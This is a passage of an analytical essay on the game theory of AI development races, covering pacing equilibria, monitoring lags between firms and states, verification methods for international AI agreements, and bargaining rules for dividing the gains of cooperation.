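Repetition therefore lets an adviser recommend a self-enforcing cooperative strategy even in a prisoner's dilemma. But both parties could still end up racing, because neither gains by holding back if it expects the other to race every month whatever happens. The repeated game therefore resembles a trust dilemma.

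An AI race also differs from a game that starts afresh each month because the danger builds up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each in a round and two safe players earn 1 each, so no single round looks like a dilemma. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68, multiplied by the chance that they don't lose those points to the risk they have accumulated. Racing is therefore worse for both than staying safe once that risk exceeds about 13%.

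### A model of pacing

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to. Their working paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, appeared less than two weeks after the heads of the big AI companies endorsed slower development.

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate λ called the hazard. Pacing means developing at speed g and keeping capability exactly at the threshold.

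A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows, with α greater than β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. When two level firms pace for ever, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. When they race for ever, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. Per unit of current profit, the two futures are worth

pacing: P = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]
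racing: R = 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

The second formula assumes that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

Their main theorem has two cutoffs for the hazard. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing instead of pacing. Below it, R is greater than P, and only racing is stable. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at the full rate α, because the rival makes no matching sacrifice. Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above the upper one, pacing is still an equilibrium, but universal racing isn't, because a leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that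 never does.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.370, so both firms would be better off pacing.

At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 and both firms prefer it, even though it is certain to end in disaster, on average after 2.5 units of time. They prefer it because in a disaster they would lose only their own future profits, which they discount heavily. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about any of the harm to society. If the firms don't care, an adviser could not honestly tell them that pacing serves their interests, so here the recommendation fails the gain test.

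Advice can matter most in the middle region, where each firm wants mutual pacing but can't bring it about by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's examples, where the hazard rises with distance, a leader paces until its rival draws level, finds that the rival keeps racing, and then races too. Its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. Because the loss from a failed attempt is so small, a firm in that position might reasonably try restraint on fairly modest evidence that its rival will respond.

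The pacing strategy also covers cases where the firms aren't level or aren't at the threshold. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may wait for it or race on for a while first. If the firms are level and slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race.

Even a small distance above the threshold counts as "far". In the example with a hazard of 0.7, the formulas imply that level firms will pause only if they are no more than about 0.035 above the threshold, a gap that two racing firms open up in 0.07 units of time. Beyond that, pausing would mean giving up too much growth while still running the risk for the whole wait. So if safety work is already well behind, as many people who call for a slowdown believe, the firms in this model would keep racing. A recommendation to pause that is right for both sides this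 year could be wrong for both by next year.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.7 is above both. Greater patience also favours pacing, at least if the hazard rises with distance. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances.

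### What hidden models do to the threat

AI companies usually have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its progress for a fixed time L, the monitoring lag, until it deploys the model. Both firms follow a grim trigger strategy, in which each develops at speed g as long as everything it observes of its rival is consistent with pacing, and otherwise races permanently.

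A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival sees anything. The rival then races too, but can't close the gap, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term is the profit from racing while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit from the open race that follows. In the example, a = 2.2 and b = 2.7. Without a lag, cheating is worth 0.370, the same as an open race. With a very long one, it is worth up to 0.455. It equals the 0.400 from pacing when L is about 0.20, and with any longer lag the threat of a renewed race no longer deters.

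The model's unit of time has no fixed length, but 0.20 units can be read as the time a firm would need to raise its profit by about half by racing while its rival stands still. In this example, pacing can last only if rivals discover a breach within that time. For an industry that grows as fast as AI, that could be a matter of months.

The tolerable lag depends heavily on how dangerous racing is:

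| Hazard | Value of racing together | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | any |

Pacing is worth 0.400 in every row. Safety progress also affects the longest tolerable lag, which rises from 0.20 to 0.55 when g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at a hazard of 0.7. A government that can't improve inspections might therefore get some of the benefit of better inspections by funding safety research.

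Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the companies and report on models before release. Firms could gain by committing to this, since each would then believe the other. But in their model it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the lag, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it.

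The paper also assumes that a model creates no risk until the firm deploys it. This is doubtful, since the paper itself cites a METR report on the risks of agents that companies use internally. If undeployed models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret risks disaster sooner. That makes cheating somewhat less attractive but leaves everyone less safe when a firm does cheat.

### When a stop is final

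In that model, a firm that pauses can always start again. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes stopping permanent and assumes that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past the point at which a firm would want to stop if its rival had stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. The argument also works for more than two firms, because the last firm still going would want to stop, so the second-last can safely stop, and so on back to the first.

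This reasoning fails when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Suppose profits have the same form as before, with α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, and a hazard of 2.5 lasts until both firms stop. Stopping together is worth 0.333 and racing for ever is worth 0.222. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and is still exposed to the risk its rival creates. If the rival takes more than 0.25 units of time on average to notice, stopping first is worth less than 0.222. Neither firm then gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster is self-enforcing, even though both would get 50% more by stopping together.

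Better monitoring creates a different problem, because each firm would rather stop second. A firm can keep developing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, so both may wait and go somewhat too far. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

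At intermediate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can make things worse. Each side loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and the temptation to wait can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Larger improvements restore that equilibrium. An adviser should therefore be wary of promising that any increase in openness will help. "Stop on the same day" may also be better advice than "stop once you have seen the others stop", because every party could follow the second rule without anyone stopping.

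### Two firms, steady safety progress and no knockout

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has two firms, but the real race has at least six companies and two states. If rivals' effects on a firm's profit add up, every firm loses less profit from a slowdown when there are more rivals, because firms in a crowded race cancel out more of each other's gains. With α = 2, β = 0.25 per rival and g = 0.5, the lower cutoff is 0.875 for two firms and 0.375 for six. The upper cutoff stays at 1.0, so the range in which advice matters most widens.

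However, more parties also mean more false alarms. In the model, a firm sees its rival's capability late but always correctly, whereas real evidence would be ambiguous. Suppose each of six parties has a 2% chance in any quarter of appearing to cheat when it hasn't. The chance of five years without a false alarm is then about 9%, and under a grim trigger the first one starts a permanent race.

A more forgiving rule would avoid that, but it would deter cheating less. This is a particular problem for an impartial adviser, because both sides may still prefer pacing to an open race after a breach, and an adviser that cared about them would presumably recommend going back to it. A party that foresees this advice will expect to get away with a small breach. The adviser could deter this better by announcing a limited penalty in advance, such as letting the others catch up before pacing resumes. This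 is close to what Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy prescribes when one firm is ahead.

The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises at a steady speed that everyone knows and nobody controls. In practice, companies do much of the safety research themselves, and since a higher threshold protects all of them, each may leave the work to the others. There is also no agreed way to measure the threshold. If A thinks safety is ahead of capability and B thinks it is behind, A can speed up in good faith and B will see it as a breach. An adviser could help by publishing a trusted estimate of where the threshold lies, even with no enforcement power.

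The assumption that matters most to the doubters is that a lead lets a side earn more but never win outright. In the example with a lag of 0.20, a side that cheats ends up earning about 10% more than it would in a level race, and its rival can still race against it. The first strike that Herd fears would leave no rival in the race.

### If the first to deploy takes everything

The financial economist David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from the doubters' premise. Two states compete to deploy AGI, and the first to succeed dominates the other so completely that retaliation is impossible. Deployment costs I. With probability π, the AGI is safe, and the first state gets its value, V, while the second gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe of size D. The payoffs are

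going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
going second: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. Going first beats going second whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But going first has a positive expected payoff only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states deploy there even though they expect to lose. With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Raising D to 1,000 raises the upper end to 262.5. Tan concludes that a greater catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, and that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work.

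In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a state that holds its fire survives. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more a state must stand to gain from a first strike for it to be worthwhile. In the AGI race, a state that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

This conclusion depends on leaving out a third possibility, that neither state deploys and both get 0. Suppose V = 30 and D = 100. The state that goes first expects −6 and the other expects −20. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first and expects −13. A state that is sure its rival will wait therefore does better by waiting too, since it gets 0 instead of −6. With these payoffs, the suicide region is a trust dilemma, and a state does better by waiting if it is at least 54% sure the other will wait. If D is 1,000, that threshold falls to 4%.

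Tan answers that the race is already under way, so a state should take its rival's acceleration as given. For a state that does so, the size of the catastrophe is indeed irrelevant. But an adviser can change what a state expects its rival to do, and a greater catastrophe then makes the adviser's task much easier.

A pause of this kind may be stable today but could fail later if AGI becomes more valuable as the technology matures, even if no one changes their mind about the danger. In the example with D = 100, once V passes 37.5, a state gains by deploying first even if the other waits, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

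Tan expects monitoring to have a similar pattern. While both states are far from AGI, a leader that can see its rival is years behind has no need to hurry. When AGI is close, a trailing state that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. The proposed remedy is to share the prize. In the example, giving the second state 40% of it would remove the incentive to deploy before the benefits outweigh the expected harm to both. But a winner with total dominance seems to have little reason to hand over that share, so the remedy is least credible in the case Tan assumes.

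The model also has a smaller problem that advice could solve. Suppose each state believes its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. The risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out, because each thinks it can lower that risk by going first. With D = 100, this adds 10 points to the advantage of going first, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. Each would then rather go first if AGI had any value. At most one of them can be right about being safer, so an impartial comparison of their safety work would remove this motive for at least one.

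### How quickly must the others notice?

When a lead is neither harmless nor certain to defeat the other sides, the question is how likely a side that cheats is to win. Aarne and Petrie (2025) reduce this question to a single number in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. This proposed technology would seal a small security processor in with each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules.

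Two states have an agreement that is worth 1 to each. One of them cheats in secret, and when the other finds out, the agreement collapses into an open race. Let U be the value of winning that race, d the chance that it ends in catastrophe for both, and w the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

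Monitoring affects w, the chance that a state that breaks the agreement wins the race. If the other state notices the violation at once, w stays near 0.5, and the longer it takes to notice, the closer w gets to 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, which makes the agreement stable as long as w is below 0.74. In the earlier moratorium example, a state that started level and raced alone the whole way won 82% of the time, so on these numbers the other state would have to notice well before the end.

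The condition also shows when the first strike ceases to matter. If U(1 − d) is below 1, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win. That requires d to be above 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5. (The report prints this threshold as 1/U, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

The result depends on how much a state wants to win. At U = 2 and d = 0.1, w has to stay below 0.56, which leaves almost no room for delay in discovery. At U = 4, even instant discovery would protect the agreement only if the chance of catastrophe was above 50%. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would have a U of 2 to 10. They chose U = 1.5 because they believe states mostly want to keep what they have. That is plausible for many governments, but Herd's most ruthless owner would differ on this point.

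The model is also a little too favourable to agreements because it treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather lose to humans than be destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on w falls from 0.74 to 0.68.

The same condition determines whether a leading state would join in the first place. With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a state with an 80% chance of winning an open race expects 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement, so it would refuse. It would join if d were above about 17%, or if the laggard offered enough concessions to make up the difference.

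The hardware could work in two ways, and the stricter one isn't always more stable. If the processors only report what the chips do, the sides can catch cheating quickly, but both keep large stocks of unrestricted chips and would race very fast if the agreement collapsed. If the processors block forbidden work, neither side can cheat until one finds a flaw in them. That state could then do the forbidden work while its rival still couldn't, so w could be much higher. Fear of such a flaw might keep states from signing.

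Large-scale tampering would be fairly easy to catch at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose examining one chip in a thousand in detail. A state that slipped in 1,000 compromised chips would have a 63% chance of being caught, rising to over 99% with 5,000. However, stealing a finished model might take only one compromised chip.

### What can anyone check today?

These devices don't yet exist in a form that rival states would trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based partly on 18 interviews with experts, surveyed the alternatives. An inspector has to establish that the computing a party declares follows the rules, and also that it has no large undeclared computing. They describe six ways to do this for work that uses thousands of AI chips over several months:

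| Method | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work | Unsolved technical problems; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices read the data that passes between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted computers for the analysis |
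| Whistleblowing | Staff report breaches through a protected channel | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | In use for other purposes; hard for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have all six, each strong enough to give meaningful evidence on its own. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the first three. The other three need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Satellite images and public information can also help, though less reliably.

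*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the work in a similar way: locating chips, checking that known chips aren't running a large training job, and confirming that safety test results are genuine. Pacing depends most on the second task, which is hard to do from outside because data centres use a great deal of power whether they are serving customers or training a new model.

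How well the human methods work depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of reporting a hidden training run in any month. If 200 people know, the chance that somebody reports it in the first month is 87%. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%, and the first report takes about five and a half months on average, which is longer than the lead between some of the top companies. Detection could also become slower as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people would need to know.

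Verification technology for parties that distrust each other still needed to be developed in 2026, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a response by Fist, Khan and colleagues to the AI employees' letter on pacing. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but warn that the version they prefer will be impossible without preparation now.

Companies in one country can monitor each other more easily than rival states can, since they can share an auditor and answer to the same courts. But the White House accord does little to help them do so. Reuters reports that the signatories will hire auditors and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, and that they will have minimum internal controls by the same date. All these measures concern the safety of a company's own models, and Google would not learn from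 them that Anthropic had started a training run early. Evaluators inside each company could reveal this if their contracts allowed them to report the pace of development to competitors as well as the results of safety tests. For now, checking a promise between Washington and Beijing to pace development would depend mainly on intelligence agencies and on insiders willing to talk.

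## Which of several acceptable bargains would an impartial adviser choose?

Even if the parties could check every promise, they would still have to agree on terms. Suppose developing advanced AI safely would produce 100 units of benefit, which a leader and a laggard can divide as they like. In an open race, the leader expects 45 units and the laggard 15. These disagreement outcomes add up to only 60 because a race may end in disaster, so an agreement gives the parties 40 more units to share.

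An even split leaves both sides better off than a race would, with the leader gaining 5 and the laggard 35. Both also gain from a 65/35 split (20 each) and an 80/20 split (35 for the leader and 5 for the laggard). The same is true of any split that gives the leader between 45 and 85. Within that range, every unit that one side gains comes from the other, so an adviser needs some further reason to recommend one split over the rest.

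### Rules for dividing the gain

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, looked for conditions that a bargain between two rational parties ought to meet. In plain words, they are:

1. Efficiency: no other available bargain is better for both.
2. Free choice of units: the bargain stays the same if a party measures its own payoffs on a different scale.
3. Symmetry: if the available bargains look the same from both sides, both parties gain the same.
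4. Independence: removing bargains that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the bargain with the highest product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement outcomes. If the leader gets x and the laggard gets y, the rule maximises (x − 45)(y − 15). A 65/35 split gives the highest possible product, 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 5 × 35 = 175 for an even split.

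If the laggard can use at most 30 units, perhaps because it has too few power plants and data centres, Nash's rule gives 70/30, the closest the parties can get to 65/35. This case also shows how the proof works. The gains are 25 for the leader and 15 for the laggard, so if we measure the leader's gain in units of 25 and the laggard's in units of 15, each party gains 1. In these units, no available bargain has gains that add up to more than 2. The larger set of all pairs of gains that add up to 2 or less is symmetric between the parties, so symmetry and efficiency together require a gain of 1 each. The parties' real options are part of this larger set and include that bargain, so by independence it is also the right choice for them.

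*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a different rule. It replaced independence with monotonicity, which requires that if A's options improve while the most that B could gain stays the same, A must not end up with less. The resulting rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When the laggard can use only 30 units, the largest possible gains are 40 for the leader and 15 for the laggard. Each party can get 73% of its largest gain, which gives a split of about 74/26.

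A third rule, equal sacrifice, makes each party fall short of its best possible outcome by the same amount. The rules agree in the simplest case and diverge as the limit on the laggard tightens:

| Rule | No limit | Laggard can use 40 | Laggard can use 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 65/35 | 65/35 | 70/30 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 65/35 | 70/30 | 74/26 |
| Equal sacrifice | 65/35 | 72.5/27.5 | 77.5/22.5 |

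Each rule can produce results that a party could reasonably resent. When the laggard can use 40 units, a share of 35 is still possible, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule cuts its share to 30 because it has lost bargains it was never going to get. Nash's rule can also leave a party worse off. Suppose A and B can each gain at most 40, and the best balanced deal gives both 30. A new inspection method then allows a deal worth 40 to B and 28 to A. Nash's rule chooses the new deal because 40 × 28 is more than 30 × 30. A loses 2 units even though its options have improved. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would instead recommend a lottery between deals that gives each party an expected gain of about 31.

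Impartiality can't settle which rule to use, because all of them treat the parties alike. If the leader and the laggard exchanged positions, they would also exchange shares. The even split is also impartial in a different sense, because it ignores who is ahead. Nash intended his rule to show what each side should expect from the chance to bargain, not to serve as a theory of justice, and his symmetry condition represents equal bargaining skill. An adviser that used his rule would recommend roughly what two equally skilled negotiators would have agreed on by themselves, including any advantage the leader got from its head start.

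The parties have a common interest in settling on some rule. With a limit of 30, the leader gets 4 more units under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule than under Nash's, but it loses 25 if disagreement over the rule leads back to a race. A public recommendation can make one option stand out, so an adviser might help just by naming a defensible split before the parties become attached to different ones.

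### Racing before the talks

All the rules in the table depend on what the parties expect without a deal, so each party has a reason to change those expectations before the talks begin. When there is no limit on the laggard, the leader's share is

½ × (total + leader's disagreement outcome − laggard's disagreement outcome),

or ½ × (100 + 45 − 15) = 65. Making the laggard's prospects one unit worse helps the leader as much as making its own one unit better.

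Suppose either party can speed up before the talks. Speeding up uses 4 of the 100 units and shifts the difference between the disagreement outcomes by 15 in that party's favour. Each cell lists the leader's final share first.

| | Laggard waits | Laggard speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader waits** | 65, 35 | 55.5, 40.5 |
| **Leader speeds up** | 70.5, 25.5 | 61, 31 |

Each party does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, but when both speed up, both end up 4 units worse off than if neither had. The prospect of an agreement has created this prisoner's dilemma. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) describes the two effects behind it, which are that costly preparations change the disagreement outcomes and reduce what is left to divide.

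Some bargaining rules give the sides more reason to strengthen their threats before they bargain. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) modelled two sides that first spend resources on "guns" and then divide disputed land by a rule they know in advance. The guns can also stand for lobbying or legal costs. Two identical sides get half the land each under every rule, so their guns gain them nothing. They arm most under a rule that splits the surplus over the disagreement outcomes equally, less under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and least under equal sacrifice. Under the equal split, a side that arms keeps the whole benefit of its stronger threat, while both sides share the resulting loss of surplus. Anbarci and colleagues could only simulate Nash's rule, which behaved most like Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

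An impartial adviser could cite this result in favor of equal sacrifice, since both sides are better off under it in the model. The argument is weaker when one side is ahead. In numerical tests, Anbarci and colleagues found that moderate differences between the sides did not change the ranking but large ones could. The result also depends on each extra piece of land being worth less than the last. In the example with 100 units and no limit, where every unit is worth the same, the three rules give the same shares and the same reason to speed up.

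Trade can remove the incentive to arm altogether. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, assumed that war would stop the two countries from trading. If the gains from trade are large enough, each country would rather own half the resource and trade than own all of it without a partner. Either equal sacrifice or an equal split of the surplus can then support peace without arms, whereas Nash's rule always leads to some arming. Whether this carries over to AI is doubtful, because a country whose AI could produce everything it wanted would need a trading partner less.

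An adviser could also announce that it will judge the disagreement outcomes as they stood on a past date, so that no party could get better terms by speeding up. Speeding up could still make the agreement fail if it raised what a party could actually expect from a race above its recommended share. An even split has the same problem, since a leader that expected 55 from a race would reject it.

The adviser's warnings can also shift the terms. If it convinces only the laggard that an open race is more dangerous than the laggard thought, the laggard's disagreement outcome might fall from 15 to 5, and the split under Nash's rule would move from 65/35 to 70/30. A party that expects this has a reason to hide how worried it is.

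### Would enough wealth make the split unimportant?

In a 2018 talk at a conference on effective altruism, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler argued that AI could make disputes over how to divide resources hardly worth having. If two parties start with 0.5 units each, total resources grow by 50%, and one party takes 90% of them, the other is left with 0.15 units. If resources instead grow a thousandfold, the party with 10% has 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Drexler calls the range of outcomes in which all parties gain greatly "Paretotopia".

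Drexler assumes that extra resources matter less to a party the more it already has. He uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is worth the same, so taking everything is only slightly better than taking half of a vast total. Trying to take everything also provokes resistance and may fail. He therefore concludes that each party does best to aim for a share that looks reasonably fair to the others.

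Suppose total resources will grow from 1 to 1,000, and the winner of a fight gets all of it while the loser keeps 1. A party that accepts half gets 500, worth ln 500 = 6.21 on the logarithmic scale. Winning is worth ln 1,000 = 6.91 and losing is worth ln 1 = 0, so the party should fight only if its chance of winning is above 6.21/6.91, or about 90%. If it valued every unit equally, the threshold would be about 50%.

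The threshold depends more on how the party values additional resources than on the size of the expansion. On the logarithmic scale, it is 70% for tenfold growth and 95% for millionfold growth. On the linear scale, it stays near 50% even for millionfold growth. Abundance would therefore do little to restrain a ruler who valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last.

Abundance also gives the adviser more acceptable bargains to choose from. Suppose one party would win a fight 80% of the time, resources will grow a thousandfold, and both parties value them logarithmically. The stronger party should then accept any share above 25%, and its rival any share above 0.4%. Nash's rule would give the stronger party about 78%. Drexler's argument is a good reason for both sides to accept some agreement, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the acceptable ones.

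In a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he adds a condition that may be hard to meet. Decision-makers must judge the whole expansion as a single step from their present position. If wealth arrives gradually, they instead make a series of decisions about modest growth, and in his own example of 50% growth, a side still gains by being greedy. The prospect of abundance would therefore have to be credible before the wealth arrived. In 2018 he thought serious policy discussion excluded such prospects, and he proposed drafting agreements informally so that governments would have them ready when events changed their minds.

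### Status, security and control

Some of the things that parties want, such as being richer than a rival, don't grow with total wealth. Suppose each party in the original example subtracts k units of satisfaction for every unit its rival gains. At 65/35 each gains 20(1 − k), so the bargain remains attractive as long as k is below 1. Before that subtraction, an even split gives the leader a gain of 5 and the laggard a gain of 35, so the leader rejects it once k is above 5/35, or about 14%. If k is 0.5, both parties accept only splits that give the leader between about 58 and 72. Envy of this kind narrows the acceptable range towards equal gains, and at k = 1 no split makes both parties more satisfied.

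Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much states care about relative gains. Joseph Grieco held that a state may turn down a beneficial deal if its rival would benefit more, because the rival could later use the extra strength against it. Duncan Snidal replied that this worry weakens as the number of states grows, since a state that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. Robert Powell argued that the worry depends on whether states could gain enough from using force to justify the losses of fighting. Snidal's reply offers less reassurance about AI if the only serious competitors are the United States and China. Applying Powell's argument requires knowing whether attack or defence has the advantage, which is still unsettled.

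To address concerns about status, Drexler suggests making everyone richer without changing who is richer than whom. Billionaires would build starships, and the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy a party that fears losing its rank, but not one that hopes to rise. He accepts in the 2024 essay that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

On security, Drexler answers that a neighbour's resources are dangerous only if the neighbour can use them to attack. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of these ideas, states that abundance addresses motivation, not security. Security would require defences that work, and inspections that reveal threats without giving away secrets. He believes advanced AI could provide both, on a scale that would make attack pointless. If he is wrong about defence, a party's safety depends on its relative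 strength, and a thousandfold increase in everyone's resources would leave it as vulnerable as before.

Control is harder to bargain over than wealth because it may be impossible to divide. If one AI system will end up stronger than all others, somebody has to decide what it does. Nash's theory allows for indivisible prizes by letting the parties draw lots. A draw that gave the leader a 65% chance of control would have the same expected value as a 65/35 split. But as with the simulated war over territory, the loser will ignore the draw if it still expects more from a race. Powell has argued that this makes indivisibility a commitment problem, because the parties would prefer the draw to a fight if they could bind themselves to respect it.

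Governments can also bargain over control together with other things, rather than dividing it on its own. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack have no money, so Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, because each gives up things the other values more. Governments could likewise trade access to AI systems for security guarantees or political concessions. Restraint may be easier to share than control, since two parties can each hold a veto over the next stage of development. A joint veto does not work for urgent decisions, such as how to respond to an attack.

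### Would the winner keep its promise?

A leader might ask the laggard to stop racing in return for a share of the benefits later. But when the balance of power is changing, terms that both sides accept today may not suit the stronger side tomorrow. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* discusses this as one cause of conflict when it applies the standard theory of war to people and AI systems, and it matters just as much between states. Powell's work on commitment problems similarly argues that a party about to become much stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still can.

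Suppose the laggard stops in return for a promised 35 units. Once the leader has superintelligence, it could take 95 by force and leave the laggard with 1. If the two then bargained again, the formula for splitting the surplus would give the leader 97 and the laggard 3. A laggard that foresees this values the promise at 3, less than the 15 it expects from racing now, so it refuses. Both sides then lose the 40 units that an agreement would have created, so the leader would give up something to be able to bind itself to its promise.

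Abundance makes such promises easier to keep. On the logarithmic scale, a winner with 1,000 units that gives away a tenth of them loses only 0.11 out of 6.91, so even a mild wish to be honourable might be enough to make it keep its word. The recipient would get 100 units, worth 4.61. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning a fight expects 0.2 × 6.91 = 1.38 from fighting, so it should accept the promise if it thinks the winner is more than 30% likely to keep it. This assumes that a broken promise, like defeat, would leave the laggard with its 1 unit. A government that feared subjugation or death would want much better odds. A summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a forum post on his recent work, lists the concentration of economic power among the questions he leaves underexplored.

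The leader could instead give the laggard computing power, technology or anything else up front that it couldn't later take back. In the example, the laggard would need roughly 12 units up front to bring its total to 15. Computing power is one of the few transfers large enough to matter, but giving it to a rival may be dangerous.

Another answer is to prevent the shift in power. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities as a remedy for conflict between people and AI. Between states, a cap would preserve the laggard's ability to respond if the leader broke its word. An agreement to advance slowly and share the benefits as they come is therefore easier to trust than one that lets a winner emerge and relies on its generosity. The laggard can accept the slower agreement without trusting the leader's character, as long as it expects to keep some leverage.

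### Pressure towards a deal

By 2025 Drexler had come to think that states might need to be pushed to cooperate. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) he gives each of two states 95 points if they cooperate on a stable defence. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. If both seek domination, each could end up with either score. He argues that states take this gamble because they don't believe a stable defence is possible, because their institutions are built around winning and losing, and because they fear that a rival will exploit any concession.

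He says that informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but his table doesn't quite support this. Taken literally, the table describes a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that expects its rival to cooperate gets 100 by dominating it and only 95 by cooperating. But that advantage is small enough that cooperation would be better if an attempt at domination had more than a 2.5% chance of failing and ending in a loss of 100. Good defences would make failure much more likely. If the chance of failure were 25%, and each side had even odds when both sought domination, a state would do better to cooperate if it was at least 69% sure that its rival would too. The game would then be a trust dilemma, in which advice can help.

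Drexler wants the state that first sees the better outcome to press its rival towards it. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he borrows from Schelling, because warnings are more credible and less provocative. A threat is a promise to punish, which is hard to believe because carrying it out may also hurt the side that made it. A warning describes what will happen anyway, such as the danger that an uncontrolled arms race will destroy both sides. Drexler also suggests that if a rival understands that mutual security is possible and still refuses it, the refusal is a sign of hostile intent. That inference is risky, because the rival might instead doubt that the proposed defences will work, or object to its share.

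His plan also has to address the incentive to race before the talks. He expects existing military competition to provide some of the leverage for a deal. But a state that builds up forces to promote a fair agreement looks much like one that wants a bigger share, and its rival may respond by building up too. An adviser avoids this problem because it has no forces to build and can only give warnings.

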